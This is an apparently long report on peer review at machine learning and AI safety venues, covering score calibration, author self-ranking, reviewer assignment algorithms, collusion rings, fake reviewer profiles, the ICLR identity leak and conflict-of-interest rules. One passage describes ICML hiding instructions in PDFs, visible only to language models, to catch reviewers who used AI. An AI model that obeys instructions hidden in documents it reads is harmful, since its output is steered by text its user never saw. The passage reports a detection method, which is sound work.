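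John Langford, who chaired ICML in 2012, tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah (2018) quote this remark in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* to show that estimating reviewers' offsets may be hopeless when each reviewer gives only a few scores.

The example also assumes that papers are assigned at random, which no serious venue does if it can find expert reviewers. A reviewer who gets the weak papers on a topic will look harsh, and a whole research area can have its own offset. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score near 5, the conference accepted 52.6 percent in the five most favored topics and 6.6 percent in the five least favored. The typical gap between two topics at that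 score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026.

The area chairs may have had good reasons for these differences, such as knowing that reviewers in one area score too harshly, but ICLR doesn't record their reasons. At a safety venue, it would be even harder to know whether such differences were justified. If the same people review nearly all the safety papers and little else, a low average could mean that the reviewers are harsh or that the papers are weak, and no formula can distinguish the two.

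Wang and Shah assume almost nothing about how reviewers use the scale. A reviewer may be lenient, harsh or erratic about the size of gaps, as long as they give better papers higher scores. In the simplest case, there are two papers and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one paper, chosen at random, so rankings are useless. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee to beat a coin toss at picking the better paper, but a randomized rule can. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w rises from 0 toward 1 as the gap between the scores grows, such as w = gap/(1 + gap).

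Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper a 9 and the worse one an 8, and the harsh reviewer would give them a 3 and a 2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 9 and 2, and the rule picks correctly about 94 percent of the time. If the harsh reviewer gets it, the scores are 3 and 8, and the rule picks correctly only about 8 percent of the time. The average over the two assignments is 51 percent. The rule always does better than chance on average because each reviewer prefers the better paper, so the gap when the scores are misleading (here 5) is always smaller than the gap when the assignment is reversed (here 7).

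One percentage point would matter little to most rejected authors. The result matters more because it shows that even badly calibrated scores contain information that a ranking leaves out. This contradicts the common belief that only reviewers' rankings are worth keeping when nobody knows how they use the scale.

Rankings are still useful when reviewers have enough papers to rank, because neither a reviewer's offset nor the scale factor changes the order. Ranking forty papers gives 780 pairwise comparisons and ranking two gives only one, so rankings, too, work better for the theory committee. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025) proposes combining reviewers' rankings with their ratings.

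### Authors who rank their own papers

Authors know their papers better than any reviewer, but they have an incentive to praise them all. They may be more honest about which of their papers is best. In Weijie Su's *isotonic mechanism*, authors with several submissions rank them. The mechanism then adjusts the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them agree with the ranking.

Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, give an example of an author whose four papers were scored 8, 7, 4 and 3 by reviewers. The author ranks the third paper above the second, so the mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average and returns 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the author calls all four equally good, the scores don't change, so an author gains nothing by praising every paper equally.

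In *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, Su proved that an honest ranking is the author's best strategy if the author's satisfaction is a sum over papers and each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much as the one before. A strict cutoff violates the second condition. Suppose a conference accepts every paper that scores 6 or more, and an author's two papers score 8 and 5. An honest ranking leaves the scores unchanged, and one paper gets in. If the author ranks the weaker paper higher, both scores become 6.5 and both papers get in.

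Su and several colleagues tried the mechanism at ICML 2023, where the rankings had no effect on decisions. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), 1,342 authors ranked their papers, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. The researchers took one review of a paper at random and adjusted its score using the authors' rankings. The adjusted score was usually closer than the original to the average of the paper's other reviews. Su, Zhang and colleagues report in *Rejoinder* (2026) that the mean squared error fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors who had ranked 17 papers each.

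The other reviews are an imperfect stand-in for quality, but the authors' rankings also predicted citations, which don't depend on the reviewers' scores. Over 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest got twice as many citations on average as those they ranked lowest. But among pairs of coauthors who compared the same two papers, 30.7 percent gave inconsistent answers, according to *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024).

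Under its cautious 2026 policy, ICML told area chairs roughly how far the adjusted score was from the original, but not in which direction. They could then recruit another reviewer or reread the reviews, so an author who lied to rescue a weak paper would mainly bring it more scrutiny. *Rejoinder* describes a randomized experiment at the same conference on whether authors with long lists benefit more. It also acknowledges that some authors may favor their students' papers over their best ones.

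Asking authors to rank their own papers is less useful at small safety venues. At ICML 2023, only 24.3 percent of authors had two or more submissions, though 77.0 percent of papers had at least one such author. A venue with 25 papers would have few rankings, and most of the long ones would probably come from developers and big research groups, whose papers would then get the most accurate scores. A company may also care which of its findings gets attention, and Su's proof doesn't cover that motive.

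### Giving the same papers to two committees

All these methods are meant to make a decision depend less on who read the paper. Three conferences have measured that dependence by having two separate committees judge the same submissions.

| Conference | Papers judged twice | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | Expected if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
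| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | about 26 percent | about 50 percent | about 74 percent |
| ESA 2018 (practical track) | 51 | 24 percent | 42 percent | 76 percent |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 22.7 percent | 50.6 percent | 77 percent |

At NeurIPS 2014, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached opposite decisions on 43 of them, or 25.9 percent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, where the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. Two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, so these percentages make the decisions look more consistent than they were. In 2021, random decisions would have produced disagreement on 35.1 percent of the papers. Decisions had become no more arbitrary since 2014, even though submissions had grown more than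 fivefold.

A weakness of the 2021 experiment was that some authors put more effort into answering the committee that already liked their paper. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The organizers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of a disputed paper. In 48 percent of answers, the area chairs said the paper was borderline. In 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

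ESA, the European Symposium on Algorithms, is much closer to a theory conference. Hannah Bast ran its experiment with two committees of 12 members each and described the results in Communications of the ACM's *PART 1*. One committee found 20 clear rejections and the other found 17, and neither considered accepting a paper that the other had clearly rejected. They agreed far less about excellence. Of the nine papers that either committee accepted without discussion, the other rejected four. NeurIPS had the same problem in 2021, when its committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and agreed on three. A conference that became much more selective would therefore rely on the judgments that reviewers make least consistently.

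The ESA experiment also tested the practice at theory conferences of discussing papers instead of correcting scores. Bast measured how similarly the two committees ranked the papers still in contention, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after members discussed each paper with its other reviewers, then fell to 0.58 after the committees compared the remaining papers with one another and voted. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 at first to 0.586 at the end.

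Fifty-one papers is a small sample, and Bast took great care to remind members to answer each other, which a busy chair may not do. Even so, the comparison favors a small committee whose members discuss the papers with each other. It gives less support for a long final meeting, because comparing the borderline papers with each other added nothing that Bast could measure.

Reviewers can also come to agree more without judging papers more accurately. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) fitted a statistical model to five years of ICLR's public scores. They counted a paper as belonging on the accepted list if it was in the top 32 percent by the quality that its reviewers' scores have in common. When they simulated the score changes that reviewers made during discussion in 2025, agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged fell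 from 61.3 to 57.7 percent. The simulation leaves out anything reviewers learned from authors' replies, so the real discussions may have helped, but higher agreement alone doesn't prove that they did.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated rerunning the ICLR 2027 selection with new reviewers. The rerun accepted 47 percent of the papers originally accepted, compared with 56 percent for 2023. Most of the decline in the last year came from having fewer reviews per paper and a scale with four grades instead of six. With three reviews on four grades, about a fifth of the papers tie at the cutoff. A small safety venue could avoid these ties simply by letting reviewers give a 5.5, as Goldreich suggests.

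### Reviewers who care about different things

Part of what the model treats as noise comes from reviewers noticing different things. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) took the papers that two NeurIPS committees each reviewed in 2021 and broke the reviews into individual criticisms. Only about a third of one committee's criticisms also appeared in the other's reviews. They estimate that a single reviewer raises around 6 percent of the issues that the whole pool of suitable reviewers would find.

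A shared checklist can help make reviewers' scores comparable. Liu and colleagues built one from past reviews and tried it on simulated committees of three AI reviewers. On NeurIPS papers, it cut the mean squared error between the committees' scores and the average opinion of a larger pool by 58 percent. A checklist gets reviewers to look at the same things, but they may still disagree about how much those things matter.

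Suppose two reviewers are scoring two safety papers. One paper proves that a monitoring system will catch a sabotaging model, under assumptions that may never hold. The other reports a messy experiment on a danger that may arrive next year. Both reviewers give the proof 9 for rigor and 3 for relevance, and the experiment 3 for rigor and 9 for relevance. But one reviewer gives rigor 80 percent of the weight and the other gives relevance 80 percent, so they rank the papers in opposite order.

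| | Proof | Experiment | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who favors rigor | 7.8 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Reviewer who favors relevance | 4.2 | 7.8 | 6 |
| Average for the paper | 6 | 6 | |

Two reviewers can disagree about which of two papers is good even if they are equally harsh and their scores are equally spread out. Standardizing their scores or correcting for harshness then makes no real difference. Averaging the scores makes both papers look mediocre, although each reviewer thought one was good and the other poor.

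AI safety researchers disagree about whether to worry more about today's misuse or about future systems that resist control, and so about whether a modest improvement to a current model counts as progress. The organizers of ILIAD found it harder than they had expected to keep a consistent standard, even for a first issue of nine papers. They hoped to bring together two communities, and had written that some academics consider alignment research sloppy and think it neglects earlier work, while some alignment researchers consider academic work slow and incremental and think it avoids the hard problems. A careful, honest reviewer from either group could give a paper a score that the other group would find baffling. ILIAD also assigned reviewers at random, so some of the inconsistency was probably due to lack of expertise.

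One remedy is to ask reviewers for separate scores on criteria such as rigor and relevance, and let the venue choose the weights. Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for the different aspects of a paper, partly because these would let chairs steer the conference deliberately. At ICLR, however, Xu and colleagues found that simple reweighting of the existing scores for soundness, contribution and presentation didn't make the overall scores comparable across topics. Choosing the weights would also be hard for a safety venue, because its editors would have to decide which risks matter, which is much of what the field disagrees about.

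Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. Two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Some variation between reviewers at least stops the same type of paper from being rejected every time.

Members of theory committees also differ in taste. *Tips for future FOCS/STOC program chairs* mentions papers with strong mathematics but doubtful relevance to computer science, and papers that introduce an interesting model but are technically trivial. The chair's rule was that an accepted paper should normally have a champion, a committee member excited enough to rank it in the top half of the program, so a paper that everyone found acceptable but nobody loved should be rejected. Under that rule, the proof and the experiment above would each have a champion, whereas averaging the scores makes both look dispensable.

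Safety venues could adopt the rule immediately, since it doesn't require a statistician or forty papers per reviewer. The danger, which the FOCS chair also describes, is a reviewer with an agenda who is really judging the whole subject rather than the paper. The chair could ignore such a review if it was unconvincing, or find another expert if the reviewer was respected in an area the committee didn't know well. In a field as small as alignment, the other expert may share the first reviewer's agenda.

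### Publishing the judgment instead of the score

Committees have to compress all this into a yes or a no, but they can publish more than that. A reviewer abstract can tell readers what the reviewers thought was good, what they doubted, and who is likely to find the paper useful. ILIAD first published such abstracts with the papers from ODYSSEY, its 2025 conference. The reviewer who wrote one could draw on the whole review discussion. The instructions suggested 150 to 500 words and asked for no overall verdict. Reviewers were to describe a weakness explicitly instead of calling the paper weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

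In his ODYSSEY paper, *Communication & Trust*, Abram Demski studies when an agent that follows a particular decision theory, a theory of how to choose, would trust its own future choices and so have no reason to rewrite itself. Daniel Herrmann, who wrote the reviewer abstract, thought the paper's more important contribution might be its definition of a "fair" decision problem, one that can penalize an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Herrmann also warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the framework fits Demski's preferred theory better than it fits rival theories.

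A mathematician and a decision theorist could both read that abstract and correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether to spend an afternoon on the paper, whereas an average score of 6 would not have helped either of them decide.

Reviewer-written abstracts have some weaknesses. The reviewer who writes the abstract may mostly repeat their own report. At the Alignment Journal, authors who can't get the wording changed may withdraw the paper, which gives everyone a reason to accept milder wording. ILIAD's organizers, however, saw very little conflict over the ODYSSEY abstracts. Rejected papers get no abstract, so readers never learn about a paper that one reviewer loved and two others thought pointless.

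Herrmann's abstract is also one person's balanced view. Readers can't tell from it whether another reviewer thought the assumptions were too strong for the theorems to matter. If reviewers of a safety paper disagree about something like that, the abstract could include a sentence on the disagreement, with each side's reason.

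## Matching papers to reviewers in a small field

Reviewers sometimes disagree about a paper because one of them doesn't know the subject. Correcting the scores won't fix this, so a venue has to send each paper to reviewers who know its subject. Theory conferences find them through committee members and the experts those members know, while large machine learning conferences use an algorithm to choose among thousands of reviewers. The specialist safety venues are too new to have a network of referees and too small to have a large pool of reviewers.

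### Bids and sub-referees

Within a few days of the deadline, the members of a theory committee see the full list of submissions and bid on them. Dulek, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) give an example scale in *A Guide for New Program Committee Members at Theoretical Computer Science Conferences*, on which −20 marks a paper the member badly wants to avoid and +20 marks one the member is very keen to get. They advise members to bid on any paper they can judge with confidence, even outside their specialty. For example, a member who knows nothing about basket weaving can still confidently reject a paper on it. Members can also bid on papers in areas where their close colleagues work, because those colleagues will probably agree to help.

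About a week after the deadline, the chair runs a program that assigns papers to reviewers. A paper by a committee member typically gets five reviewers instead of three. The chair may then change a fair number of assignments by hand. Omer Reingold found this stage harder than expected at FOCS 2013, and lightened the load slightly by persuading several authors to withdraw misplaced papers.

Committee members then have about a month to complete their reviews. They generally review half of their papers themselves and send the rest to sub-referees. They tend to keep the papers they wanted to read anyway and the ones that are easy to dismiss. Dulek and colleagues estimate that reviewing a paper with a chance of acceptance takes at least half a working day. If the ideal expert has no time for a full report, a member can ask them for an informal opinion on one point and tell the committee about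 it.

In *On the Importance and Risks in Using Sub-Reviewers*, Reingold argued that sub-referees are there to supply expertise the committee lacks, and that saving members' time is a side effect. An overconfident committee will misjudge papers whose background it doesn't know, but one that relies too heavily on outsiders risks turning FOCS into "a collection of mini-conferences run by separate sub-communities". Reingold therefore asked members to form their own opinion of every paper assigned to them and to treat the outside report as one input.

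Sub-referees normally work for free, but they have other reasons to agree. Reliable sub-refereeing is one way young theorists get invited onto a committee, and the guide warns that the community will notice members who do the job badly. People who expect to meet again as authors, referees and job applicants also have good reason to respond to each other's requests.

### Assignment as an optimization problem

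The chairs of a conference with 20,000 submissions can't know who would be good at reviewing what. Their software computes an *affinity score* for each pair of reviewer and paper, usually by comparing the submission's text with the reviewer's past publications. Bids then raise or lower the score. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, give the formula that the AAAI used in 2022:

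> score = base^(1/bid)

The base is a number between 0 and 1 that combines text similarity with overlap in subject areas. The bid is 0.05 for "not willing", 1 if the reviewer entered nothing, and 4 for "eager". An eager reviewer with a weak base of 0.3 scores 0.74, which ranks above a reviewer with a base of 0.7 who didn't bid and so stays at 0.7. Bidding therefore gives reviewers a lot of power over which papers they get.

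The software then chooses all the assignments together. Let x(r, p) be 1 if reviewer r gets paper p, and 0 otherwise. The task is to

> maximize the sum of score(r, p) · x(r, p) over all pairs

under three conditions:

- Every paper gets the required number of reviews.
- No reviewer gets more than the maximum load.
- x(r, p) is 0 for every pair with a conflict of interest.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) solved it for an artificial conference with 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers in just under ten minutes.

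A tiny conference shows what a conflict does. Suppose there are three papers and three reviewers, each paper needs one review, and each reviewer takes one paper. The scores are:

| | Monitoring proof | Sabotage experiment | Interpretability paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The best assignment gives A the proof, B the experiment and C the interpretability paper, for a total of 2.4. If A used to supervise the proof's author and so can't review it, the best remaining assignment gives the proof to B and the experiment to A, and the total falls to 1.7. The proof's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The experiment's score drops more, from 0.8 to 0.4, although its authors have no conflict with anybody.

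In a pool of thousands, the next-best reviewer is often nearly as good as the best, so a conflict does little harm, but in a small field a single conflict can leave several papers with reviewers who barely know the subject. On a theory committee, B can send the proof to a fourth person who isn't in the table, which the algorithm can't do.

### Collusion, fake reviewers and random assignment

Reviewers can bid freely, and nobody can check whether their bids are sincere. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a case at a computing conference where committee members and authors formed a *collusion ring*, agreeing to bid on and push for each other's papers. Reviewers can also bid on papers to get them rejected. Two or three people who object to a line of research may be able to keep it out of a conference for years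 by repeatedly bidding on papers about it. Alignment researchers disagree about which kinds of work are worth doing at all, so the organizers of their venues should probably worry about hostile bids as much as friendly ones.

Colluders used to be colleagues, but *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes strangers who find each other on WhatsApp, Telegram and X. They exchange submission numbers, bid on each other's papers and promise high scores. It's a little surprising that this works. Once a colluder has been assigned the partner's paper, writing a flattering review only adds effort and risk, because the partner decides separately what to write in return. In a one-off deal, both should therefore break their promises, and since both can foresee this, neither should bother making the deal.

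Xing and Brian argue that the deals last because they can be enforced. Authors see their own reviews, so they can tell whether a partner kept the deal. The next deadline is only months away, and the group remembers who cheated. In their simulated conference, a deal between two people raised the chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted papers, so the organizers would see nothing odd in their statistics.

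A researcher can also cheat alone, by signing up as a reviewer under someone else's name and publication record and then trying to get assigned their own papers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenReview, a nonprofit platform that runs the reviewing for most of the top AI conferences, found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. All 94 had email addresses that OpenReview had verified, 92 of them from reputable universities. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, so a cheat with one real account could make an address that looked like a professor's. Many conferences also reuse their reviewer lists from year to year, so they may keep inviting an impostor they haven't caught.

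The main defense against these schemes is to make assignment partly random. Jecmen and colleagues let the chair cap the probability of any one pairing at, say, 50 percent. The linear program computes probabilities instead of a fixed assignment, and a lottery uses them to draw an assignment that respects everyone's load. With that cap, a reviewer who manipulates bids perfectly gets the targeted paper at most half the time. If two colluders' draws are independent, they both get each other's papers at most a quarter of the time.

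The cap makes the match worse. On data from ICLR 2018, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers, a 50 percent cap kept 90.8 percent of the best possible total score. In the three-reviewer example, before the conflict is added, the same cap keeps only 79 percent. The lottery uses the ideal assignment half the time, and otherwise has to use one in which no reviewer gets their best paper and the total score is 1.4.

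A tight cap can be impossible to meet. If each paper needs three reviews and no reviewer may have more than a 10 percent chance of being assigned to a given paper, each paper needs at least 30 eligible reviewers. One of the conferences that Jecmen and colleagues tested had 24, and the program found no solution. A 50 percent cap requires only six reviewers per paper, but if only four of them are experts without a conflict, on average at least one of the three reviews will come from someone else.

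Saveski and colleagues studied the cap's effect at AAAI 2022, which set it at 52 percent, and at a 2021 workshop on differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data. The workshop had 95 papers and 35 reviewers, and set the cap at 50 percent. Because the lottery sometimes picked reviewers other than the program's top matches, the researchers could estimate how well other assignments would have worked. They found that the cap had reduced reviewers' self-rated expertise very little.

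The workshop is encouraging for small venues, because it had hardly more reviewers than a traditional theory committee. But differential privacy is a narrow subject, and most of the 35 reviewers could probably follow most of the papers. Alignment research ranges from decision theory to experiments on language models, so a paper's second-choice reviewer may work on something much further from its topic.

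The cap can also leave assignments less random than they could be. If three reviewers suit three papers equally well, a 50 percent cap may leave each paper with only two possible reviewers. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) changes the objective so that each increase in the probability of a reviewer-paper pair adds less than the last. This favors giving each of the three reviewers a one-third chance of getting each paper.

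NeurIPS used a version of this method in 2024 and 2025. In the artificial conference built by Cui and colleagues, however, it produced 117 pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers and were assigned them, compared with 86 under ordinary assignment. Adding an explicit penalty for such swaps, along with penalties for putting past coauthors on the same paper and for a lack of geographic variety, left one swap and lowered the total score by 2.6 percent.

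Xing and Brian point out that the lottery also makes it harder for colluders to enforce a deal. If a reviewer isn't assigned a partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the reviewer bid and lost or never bid. That should break up deals between strangers, but it will do less to stop two old friends in a small field, who already trust each other and may never need to make an explicit deal.

### A leak at ICLR and 497 rejections at ICML

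Random assignment gives no protection if someone publishes the reviewers' names. According to ICLR's statement, its organizers learned on November 27, 2025 of a flaw in OpenReview that exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45 percent of the conference, and circulated them. The next morning the organizers found that a commenter had publicly named the reviewers of 600 papers. Some authors and reviewers appeared to be trying to collude, and outsiders were harassing reviewers and offering them bribes. Reports suggested that people might have known of the flaw since November 11.

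The organizers froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its pre-discussion state, and gave each paper a new area chair. They rejected the simpler option of starting again with new reviewers because the extra load would have been unreasonable. The new area chairs had to work out how each discussion would have ended.

In a retrospective, ICLR reported that a paper's chance of acceptance had depended on its reviewers' opinions in much the same way as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. That result is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but an author whose reply had just won over a hostile reviewer may still have lost out.

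The leak also exposed people at many other conferences, according to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*. ICML responded by doubling its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for security audits. Small venues depend on OpenReview too, and ILIAD chose it for the second issue of its proceedings.

ICML requires each submission to name one of its authors as a *reciprocal reviewer*, which guarantees a supply of reviewers but doesn't ensure that they are enthusiastic. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) set out two policies on AI. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their reviews. Authors could insist on Policy A, but no reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so the assignment program also had to take these preferences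 into account.

To catch violations, the organizers hid text in each PDF, visible only to a language model, with instructions to include two phrases in the review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The method was easy to evade, and people knew about it for most of the review period, but it still caught 795 reviews (about 1 percent of the total) by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case, and ICML estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

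ICML rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2 percent of submissions. These papers were tied to 398 reciprocal reviewers, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, a post by Agarwal and colleagues that they corrected on March 26. The original version gave the number as 506, which was the total number of reviewers the organizers had flagged. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration.

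The organizers said they weren't judging the quality of the flagged reviews. But many of these reviewers had apparently pasted a paper into a chatbot and copied the answer, after choosing or accepting a rule against doing so. A venue that requires authors to review will get some reviews like that. The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers use AI freely and hold them responsible for the result, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce.

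### How two safety venues look for reviewers

ILIAD also required its authors to review, and at first assigned them two papers each at random. Its organizers later wrote that people had often reviewed work outside their expertise. Random assignment is very hard to manipulate, but in the three-reviewer example it would produce an average total of 1.63, which is worse than the best assignment with the conflict. Random assignment takes almost no time, so it can't explain much of the eight-month delay.

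For the second issue, ILIAD aimed to finish within two months. It planned to post submissions publicly and accept unsolicited reviews, and the editor could forward the useful ones. The organizers also said they might ask for authors' help in finding qualified and "reasonably unbiased" reviewers for interdisciplinary papers. They preferred an imperfect review of a worthwhile paper to no review.

The Alignment Journal's founders want to recruit reviewers from the whole research community. They plan to announce each paper that passes a first screening and let any researcher nominate themselves or somebody else to review it. The editors will check nominees' expertise as they would anyone's. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but the editors will typically invite at most one of the people they suggest. The founders are also testing language models that suggest reviewers, and call the results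 promising. If the journal grows enough to need automatic assignment, they will consider the method that NeurIPS used.

A self-nomination is an eager bid from someone outside the committee. Like any eager bid, it may come from someone fascinated by the paper, or from the author's friend or rival. Strangers who want to trade favors take a risk when they first reveal which papers are theirs, but a public list with the authors' names removes that risk. The founders think the bias will be no larger than with reviewers suggested by authors, and probably much smaller. An editor who picks reviewers one paper at a time can also look into a volunteer's motives. Because the journal names the reviewers of accepted papers by default, readers could notice if two people kept approving each other's work.

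The evidence on bids favors matching by language models over letting reviewers volunteer. At the differential privacy workshop, Saveski and colleagues estimated that reviewers' expertise would have been higher if the assignment program had given their past publications 75 to 90 percent of the weight, instead of weighting publications and bids equally. A bid is apparently a weaker sign of expertise than having written something similar, although an interested reviewer may work harder.

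Both safety venues hope that money will get reviewers to agree and to take care. ODYSSEY, ILIAD's 2025 conference, offered flat fees, and the journal's founders have proposed a formula:

| | ODYSSEY | Alignment Journal (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful or standard review | $200 | $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices |
| Excellent review | $400 | Double the standard rate |
| Early delivery | Nothing | $100 for each week before the four-week deadline |
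| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |

Under the formula, a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, earns $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early earns $1,200, or $1,500 with the reviewer abstract. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, because the research usually costs $50,000 to $200,000. ODYSSEY's fees came to about $850 per paper. Its reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond after the conference, possibly because the fee didn't depend on how they handled the discussion. The conference deadline may also explain why the first reports were prompt.

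The founders acknowledge that paying reviewers creates conflicts of interest. An editor decides whether a review is excellent, and so can pay friends more. Reviewers may suspect that favorable verdicts pay better, or waste time disputing the grades their reviews receive. Because long papers cost more to review, editors on a budget may prefer short ones, though the founders don't entirely object to that. Outsiders may see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

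Payment may also weaken the motives that make people review for free. Some of the most useful reviewers can't accept payment, including most employees of the UK's AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign students on education visas. The journal plans to offer a donation to charity instead, which its founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

### Sub-refereeing in a small field

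Sub-refereeing seems well suited to a small field like AI safety, because the committee doesn't need to contain every kind of expert. Alignment papers borrow from probability, complexity theory, economics and philosophy, all of which have plenty of competent referees. A complexity theorist who has never read an alignment paper could check a proof that a monitoring system catches a sabotaging model. The committee member who sent out the paper could then judge whether the proof's assumptions will hold for any model that matters.

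The method also makes it harder for impostors to get in. The people behind the 94 fake profiles did so by filling out forms or creating accounts, which would have helped little if committee members had chosen reviewers by writing to colleagues they had known for years. Authors can also do little to steer their paper toward a reviewer whom a member will pick later.

The Alignment Journal's action editors already do much of what a theory committee member does. But the journal's founders expect editors to moderate the discussion without studying the paper closely, whereas Reingold wanted committee members to form their own opinion. If the reviewers are a probabilist and an economist, the action editor may be the only one who knows why an alignment researcher would care about the result. An editor who hasn't studied the paper will find it hard to tell when both reports have missed the point.

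Motivation is a bigger obstacle. A young theorist who referees well for STOC may join its committee in a few years, but a probabilist who referees an alignment paper gets no comparable reward and may never hear from anyone in the field again. Paying reviewers is a sensible substitute, but the journal had only three of the nine reviewers it needed when it opened to everyone, so it's not clear that this works.

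The other obstacle is that committee members ask people they know to referee. In theoretical computer science this still leaves a choice of referees for most topics. In alignment, the people a member knows best are likely to know the authors too, or to share an employer or funder with them. Double-blind review makes these conflicts harder to avoid. STOC committee members pick sub-referees without seeing the authors' list of conflicts, and under the same rule in a small field, a member could easily ask an author's closest collaborator. A safety venue that wants both sub-referees and anonymous authors would need the chair to check every proposed sub-referee for conflicts before the paper goes out.

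Sub-refereeing is therefore likely to work well for papers whose hardest questions belong to an older discipline, and less well for papers that only a few dozen alignment researchers can judge. It would still have improved ILIAD's first issue at no cost. The organizers could have let reviewers pass unfamiliar papers to someone better qualified, with the original reviewer remaining responsible for the report. About 120 people were at the conference, so a suitable reader was probably often in the same building. When no suitable reader is present, organizers could use a language model to search publication records for a mathematician whom nobody on the committee has met.

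## Conflict-of-interest rules at theory conferences

Theory conferences rely on authors to identify most reviewer conflicts. For its 2026 meeting, STOC told authors to name only people in six categories:

1. Family members and close friends.
2. Doctoral advisors and advisees, however long ago, and postdoctoral or undergraduate mentors and mentees from the past five years.
3. People with the same affiliation.
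4. People involved in an alleged incident of harassment, whether or not anyone reported it.
5. Reviewers who owe the author a favor, for example because they recently asked for a reference letter.
6. Frequent or recent collaborators, and people who share funding with the author, if the author believes they can't review the work objectively. This covers the past two years and the coming one.

An author with some other good reason can write to the chair or to a *ToC advocate*, one of the volunteers who support theorists who have experienced harassment. Four advocates sat on the 2026 committee. If the chair doubts a declaration, an advocate can verify the reason confidentially.

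STOC can reject a paper for declaring a false conflict of interest, but its call for papers lists no penalty for omitting a real one. An author worried about rejection is therefore safer declaring too few conflicts than too many.

### A list designed to prevent retaliation

Theorists designed the list mainly to guard against retaliation, which is why it seems a strange way to prevent favoritism. In 2018, the bodies behind STOC, FOCS, SODA and several other theory venues appointed a committee, chaired by Sandy Irani, to propose measures against harassment. *Report from the Ad hoc committee to Combat Harassment and Discrimination* (Blum, Chambers and colleagues, 2018) called paper review "the most likely avenue for retaliation" against someone who has accused a colleague of harassment or turned down an unwanted invitation. An anonymous reviewer can punish a student with one unenthusiastic review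 without being asked to explain it.

Letting authors exclude reviewers creates two problems. If the form has a box for harassment, ticking it amounts to an accusation. If authors don't need a reason, they can exclude every expert who might find a mistake. To address both problems, Blum and colleagues proposed a closed list of reasons that includes harassment alongside ordinary ones, such as family ties. Authors would not have to specify which reason applies, and advocates would check suspicious claims.

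Their sample wording had five categories, including advisors from the past ten years, managers, and collaborators "whom you feel cannot objectively review your work". STOC's list has no time limit for doctoral advisors, covers everyone at the same institution, and adds favors and joint funding, but it also leaves the author to judge whether a collaborator can be objective. In *Update and follow-up on the Safe ToC initiative*, Irani reported that some conferences were adopting author-declared conflicts, and thought these especially important for authors who feared an unfair review after a harassment incident.

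Relying on the author makes sense for that purpose. Authors who fear a reviewer have a reason to name that person, and they usually know more than the chair does about the risk of an unfair review. The form also asks about friends on the committee, but authors don't have the same incentive to name them.

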